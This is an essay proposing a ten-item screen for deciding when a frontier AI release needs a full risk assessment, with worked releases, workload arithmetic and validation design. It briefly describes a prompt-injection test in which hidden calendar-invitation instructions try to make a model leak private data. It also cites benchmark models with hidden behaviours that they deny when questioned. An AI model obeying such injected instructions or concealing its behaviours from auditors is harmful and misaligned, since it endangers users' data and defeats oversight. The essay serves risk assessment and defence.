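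Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept repeated reminders about the same patient. The researchers found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert over time, or that a heavy workload alone made them ignore alerts. This suggests that designers should worry most about how many alerts each case triggers and how often those alerts are repeated.

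Override items can be worth adding even if their false alarms make staff less attentive. Suppose a screen flags 100 common cases and staff properly follow up 90% of its alarms. New override items flag five rare cases as well, but the extra false alarms reduce follow-up to 84%. Staff now miss six additional common cases and catch about four rare ones. The change is worthwhile if each rare case is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a common one. This assumes that staff follow up the new alarms as often as the old ones, which may be optimistic when nearly all the new alarms are false.

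Making severe alerts look different seems to help. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same set of drug interaction alerts. One sorted the alerts into three levels of severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and only 34% at the second. However, the first hospital's software did not allow doctors to override the most severe alerts, so the comparison overstates the benefit of sorting them.

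Forcing people to comply can also cause harm. A randomised trial by Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that was very hard to override, meant to stop doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors responded as desired 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the usual warning. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed. An override item is safer if it forces someone to look at the case but leaves the final decision open.

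Alert fatigue is probably a smaller problem for screens that people use less often. A doctor may see dozens of alerts in a day, while a company may screen a few suppliers a week and an AI developer a few models a month. At that pace, the cost of the extra assessments is likely to matter more than lost attention. Designers can control both by setting a limit on false alarms before they choose any items. If the limit is 3% of harmless cases, they can include three override items that each flag 1% of them, or about 30 that each flag 0.1%.

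## A short screen for a new frontier AI model, worked through

An AI company could combine most of these methods in a one-page screen to decide whether a release needs a full risk assessment. The screen below is an illustration, not an established standard. A release means a new model, an update to an old one, or an existing model put to a new use. Staff compare each release with the last version that had a full assessment.

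### The ten items

| | Question | Who answers, and on what evidence | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the model score over 5 points higher on any test for a tracked risk, or pass a fixed warning score for the first time? | Testing team, from scores with refusals removed | Full assessment (override) |
| 2 | Does it comply with harmful requests more often, or has the company weakened a safeguard? | Safeguards team, from refusal tests and the change log | 1 point |
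| 3 | Did its training include new material or methods in a dangerous field, such as virology or hacking? | Training team, from data records | 1 point |
| 4 | Does it have new tools, memory or access? | Engineers, from the list of permissions | 1 point |
| 5 | Will it reach a new group of users, or ten times as many people? | Product manager, from the launch plan | 1 point |
| 6 | Will people rely on it in a new way, such as for care, company or critical decisions? | Product manager and an outside specialist, from the launch plan | 1 point |
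| 7 | Did any safety test give a result that the testers can't explain? | Testing team, from complete test logs | Full assessment (override) |
| 8 | Could anything new about the release lead to severe harm that no test covers? | The executive responsible for the risk and an outside reviewer, from a written account of how the harm could happen | Full assessment (override) |
| 9 | Has an incident, attack or study undermined an assumption in the last full assessment? | Security staff, from internal and public reports | 1 point |
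| 10 | Does the release carry any other risk of serious harm? | Everyone above, separately, and two outside testers who have each spent a day with the model | A named reviewer orders a full assessment or explains in writing why not, within five working days |

Two points also lead to a full assessment, while one point leads to a targeted check of whatever changed. "Unknown" counts as yes on the three override items. On the one-point items, staff have three days to find the answer before "unknown" scores a point.

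Severe harm means at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses over a year. These figures come from OpenAI's governance framework, which applies them to a single incident.

Item 8 covers only what is new about a release. Otherwise every release would need a full assessment, because nobody can test some severe risks well in any model. The older untested risks go on a standing list, which assessors review at each full assessment. Every product gets a full assessment at least once a year.

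### The proposals behind the items

Most AI safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a broader search, based on the method nuclear engineers use to estimate the risk of core damage. Assessors work through four categories: the system's abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could harm. Items 1 and 3 to 6 roughly follow these categories.

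For each category, assessors trace the steps that could lead from the system to harm and estimate the probability of each. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 1% chance that the misuse causes severe harm. The probability of the whole chain is 1 in 2,000. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, the lowest being below 1 in a trillion. The summary gives the highest risk in each category instead of the average, and the screen includes override items, so that a long list of mild risks can't hide a severe one.

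Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over detail, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is also a good argument for a short screen, although their own method isn't short, even though it comes in versions from shallow to deep. There is little evidence for the method so far. Specialists from high-risk industries reviewed drafts and liked the step-by-step treatment of complicated scenarios, but the workbook for applying it was an early version that had only begun user testing.

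The catch-all question draws on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends that companies use open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a preset list of harms. Its example of a possible finding is a model's ability to read very long documents. Testers who check only what a model learned about biology in training could miss the help it gives once a user supplies the relevant papers. The paper also recommends using both internal and outside teams, then examining each finding in stages, with more thorough work on those that look serious.

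They would also let a company exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas OpenAI's measurability criterion lets OpenAI leave out a risk because no good test for it exists.

Open-ended testing also has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red-teaming can miss important classes of risk, and that its results depend on who is on the team, their instructions and the tools the model can use. Two testers who spend a day with a model are more likely to notice a worrying use of the product than a rare failure.

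The questions about tools, users and uses also respond to gaps identified in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). This Oxford-led paper reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists unsolved problems without proposing solutions. It finds that many companies' frameworks cover a model's tools and the setting in which people use it less systematically than its abilities and tendencies. Many harms also appear only after other products incorporate a model and large numbers of people use it. Incident databases can't fill the gap because they record only what has already happened.

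Small increases in risk can still add up from one full assessment to the next, a problem Ziosi and colleagues also discuss. The fixed warning score in item 1 partly addresses this because it stays the same when the company completes another assessment.

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) offers a precedent for treating "unknown" as a warning. It presents three questionnaires for organisations that use other companies' models. Someone who knows the planned use completes the first, and data scientists complete the other two. "Not found in the documentation" is an acceptable answer to questions about the model. If a supplier doesn't say whether it screened its training data for toxic content, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output as a potential risk, since there is no evidence against it. They leave the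 final rule to each organisation. Their design covers five risks, relies on a panel of five researchers and has only an invented example to support it.

Item 9 follows *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop. Participants didn't agree on how often companies should update their risk models, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule alone was not enough and that new evidence, such as a new kind of attack or a failed assumption, should prompt an update.

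### Three invented releases

| Release | Items that fire | Result | Screen limited to tracked risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update with calendar access | 4 | Targeted check | Clears it without checking the new access |
| Small model distilled from a larger one | 1, 3 and 7 | Full assessment | Catches it, unless the company exempts smaller copies from testing |
| Existing model sold as a companion | 4, 5, 6 and 8 | Full assessment | Clears it, or never starts |

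The routine update improves a model's Korean and lets it read and edit users' calendars. The model's scores on tracked risks change by less than a point. The update triggers only the screen's item about new access, so engineers check whether a stranger could make the model leak private data by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. If 500 varied attempts all fail, attacks of that kind probably succeed less than 0.6% of the time.

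They don't need to repeat the biology tests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls for new evidence only where it changes something the old evidence depended on. The amount of retesting should also depend on the stakes and how hard the change is to understand. Adding access to a calendar is a fairly clear change, whereas a new training method might affect almost anything.

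In the second case, a company distils a small coding model from a large one that has already passed a full assessment. The small model does worse on general benchmarks, as expected. But its developers also trained it on thousands of bug-hunting exercises, and it scores 58% on a hacking test of 1,000 tasks, compared with 41% for the large model. The higher score triggers item 1, and the exercises trigger item 3. The testers can't at first explain why a weaker model is better at hacking, which triggers item 7.

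Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that capability tests can miss "jagged" models, which are much stronger in some areas than in others. A company that relied on the general benchmarks might have treated this model as a harmless smaller copy, but running its usual hacking test would have caught it without the other nine items.

In the third case, a company takes a model it assessed six months ago, lets it remember conversations indefinitely and sells it as a long-term companion to 5 million people, many of them lonely. The model's scores on every tracked risk are unchanged. A screen limited to tracked risks would stop at item 1, and a company that screened only new models wouldn't run the screen at all.

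The new memory, users and form of reliance score three points, which is enough for a full assessment. Item 8 also applies because no test covers what happens to people who confide in the model for months. The harm could plausibly be severe. At the UK suicide rate, about 570 in every 5 million people die by suicide each year, so a 9% rise would mean about 50 more deaths. The companion might equally make people less lonely and prevent some suicides, but the company wouldn't know without assessing it.

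A trial that followed 50,000 users for three months would be far too small to detect a 9% change in suicides. Assessors would have to measure earlier signs instead, such as whether users withdraw from friends and how the model responds when a user is in crisis after weeks of conversation. The company could then expand the service gradually while continuing to monitor those signs.

### The workload for 40 releases a year

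Suppose a company makes 40 releases a year, and four of them need a full assessment. Among the other 36, item 1 fires wrongly 3% of the time, item 7 fires wrongly 5% of the time, and item 8 and each of the six one-point items fire wrongly 10% of the time. Answers to the catch-all lead the reviewer to order an unnecessary assessment for 2% of releases. If these errors are independent, the share of harmless releases that get a full assessment is

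1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90) × (0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵) × 0.98 ≈ 28%

The first bracket is the chance that no override item fires, and the second is the chance of scoring at most one point. The company would run about ten unnecessary full assessments a year, plus the four necessary ones if the screen catches them all.

The table assumes 20 hours for each screen (including 16 for the two outside testers), 40 for a targeted check and 400 for a full assessment.

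| False-alarm rates | Full assessments, including the four needed | Targeted checks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half those above | 9 | 8 | 4,720 |
| As above | 14 | 10 | 6,800 |
| Twice those above | 25 | 9 | 11,160 |
| No screen, full assessment for every release | 40 | 0 | 16,000 |

With the stated rates, the screen saves more than half of the work. If the rates double, it saves less than a third.

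The 3% rate for item 1 is realistic only if the tests are large. Suppose two equally capable models each solve about 40% of the tasks on a test. With 100 tasks, the newer model would score over 5 points higher by chance nearly a quarter of the time. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen about 1% of the time on a single test, and about 3% of the time on at least one of three tests, one for each tracked risk.

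Item 8 is the most expensive question because it causes about three of the ten unnecessary assessments. Those take roughly 1,150 staff hours a year, which cost about $170,000 at $150 an hour. The item is worth that cost if it has at least a 1 in 5,800 chance each year of preventing a $1 billion loss. Delays to harmless releases would add to the cost, possibly by more than the staff time does.

### Whether developers would just answer "none"

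A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to answer the catch-all with "none". Wisakanto and colleagues say their method depends on honest assessors with independent incentives. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the definitions in a classification scheme to reduce their regulatory burden. Developers also don't always keep their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. In their assessment, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

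A company can also change the questions. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. One developer had required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also accounts for better methods. The developer replaced this requirement with a risk report every three to six months, and announced the new schedule without saying that it had dropped the old trigger.

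The objection is strong for items 8 and 10, which depend on judgement, but weaker for the questions about tools and users, because outsiders can check those answers against the launched product. In the companion case, items 4, 5 and 6 would have led to a full assessment even if everyone had answered "no" to item 8 and "none" to the catch-all.

Some rules would make an empty answer harder to give. The outside testers could send their answers directly to the reviewer, who would report to the company's board rather than to the head of the product. Campos and colleagues recommend a similar reporting line for internal auditors, and want developers to promise not to suppress outsiders' findings. The board could also watch for long runs of "none". If one release in five gives somebody a real concern to report, the chance of 20 releases in a row without one is only about 1%. A company could still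 hide its plans from the outside testers, and preventing that would take a regulator with the power to inspect.

### What a validation study would need

The other objection, that nobody has validated this screen or any like it, is true. Researchers who build tools for assessing AI risk often test them by asking users what they think. In *RiskLens* (2026), for example, participants rated their own plans for assessing a product's risks on 11 qualities, such as completeness and confidence, before and after using the tool. Such ratings can show that people find a tool helpful, but not that it catches more harm.

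In a proper study, assessors who didn't know the screen's result would fully assess every release, including those the screen cleared. They would look for any serious harm, tracked or not, and follow each release for at least a year. Two teams would screen each release separately to show how much the answers depend on who gives them. The researchers would set the questions and cut-offs in advance.

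The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. A company with four releases a year that need a full assessment would take 25 years to reach the 100 cases that researchers recommend for testing a medical rule. Ten similar companies could pool their results and get there in two and a half years, but even 100 cases might include only one or two like the companion.

Researchers could add cases by planting dangers in models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. If a screen flagged all 56, its true miss rate for such models would probably be below about 5%. But the set contains only 14 kinds of behaviour, and if models with the same behaviour tend to pass or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 19%.

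AuditBench also found that audits succeeded much more often on some models than on others, depending on how the models were trained, so a study that used only the easier ones would make the screen look better than it is. Planted behaviours can't represent dangers that nobody has imagined, and they don't test the screen's questions about users and uses. To test those questions, researchers could write realistic launch plans and hide a route to severe harm in some of them.

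The study should also compare the screen with a shorter one that contains only item 1. By the estimates above, the longer screen would lead to about nine more unnecessary full assessments a year. If it also caught one more serious case every two years, catching each extra case would take 18 unnecessary assessments, or 7,200 hours of work, plus the targeted checks.
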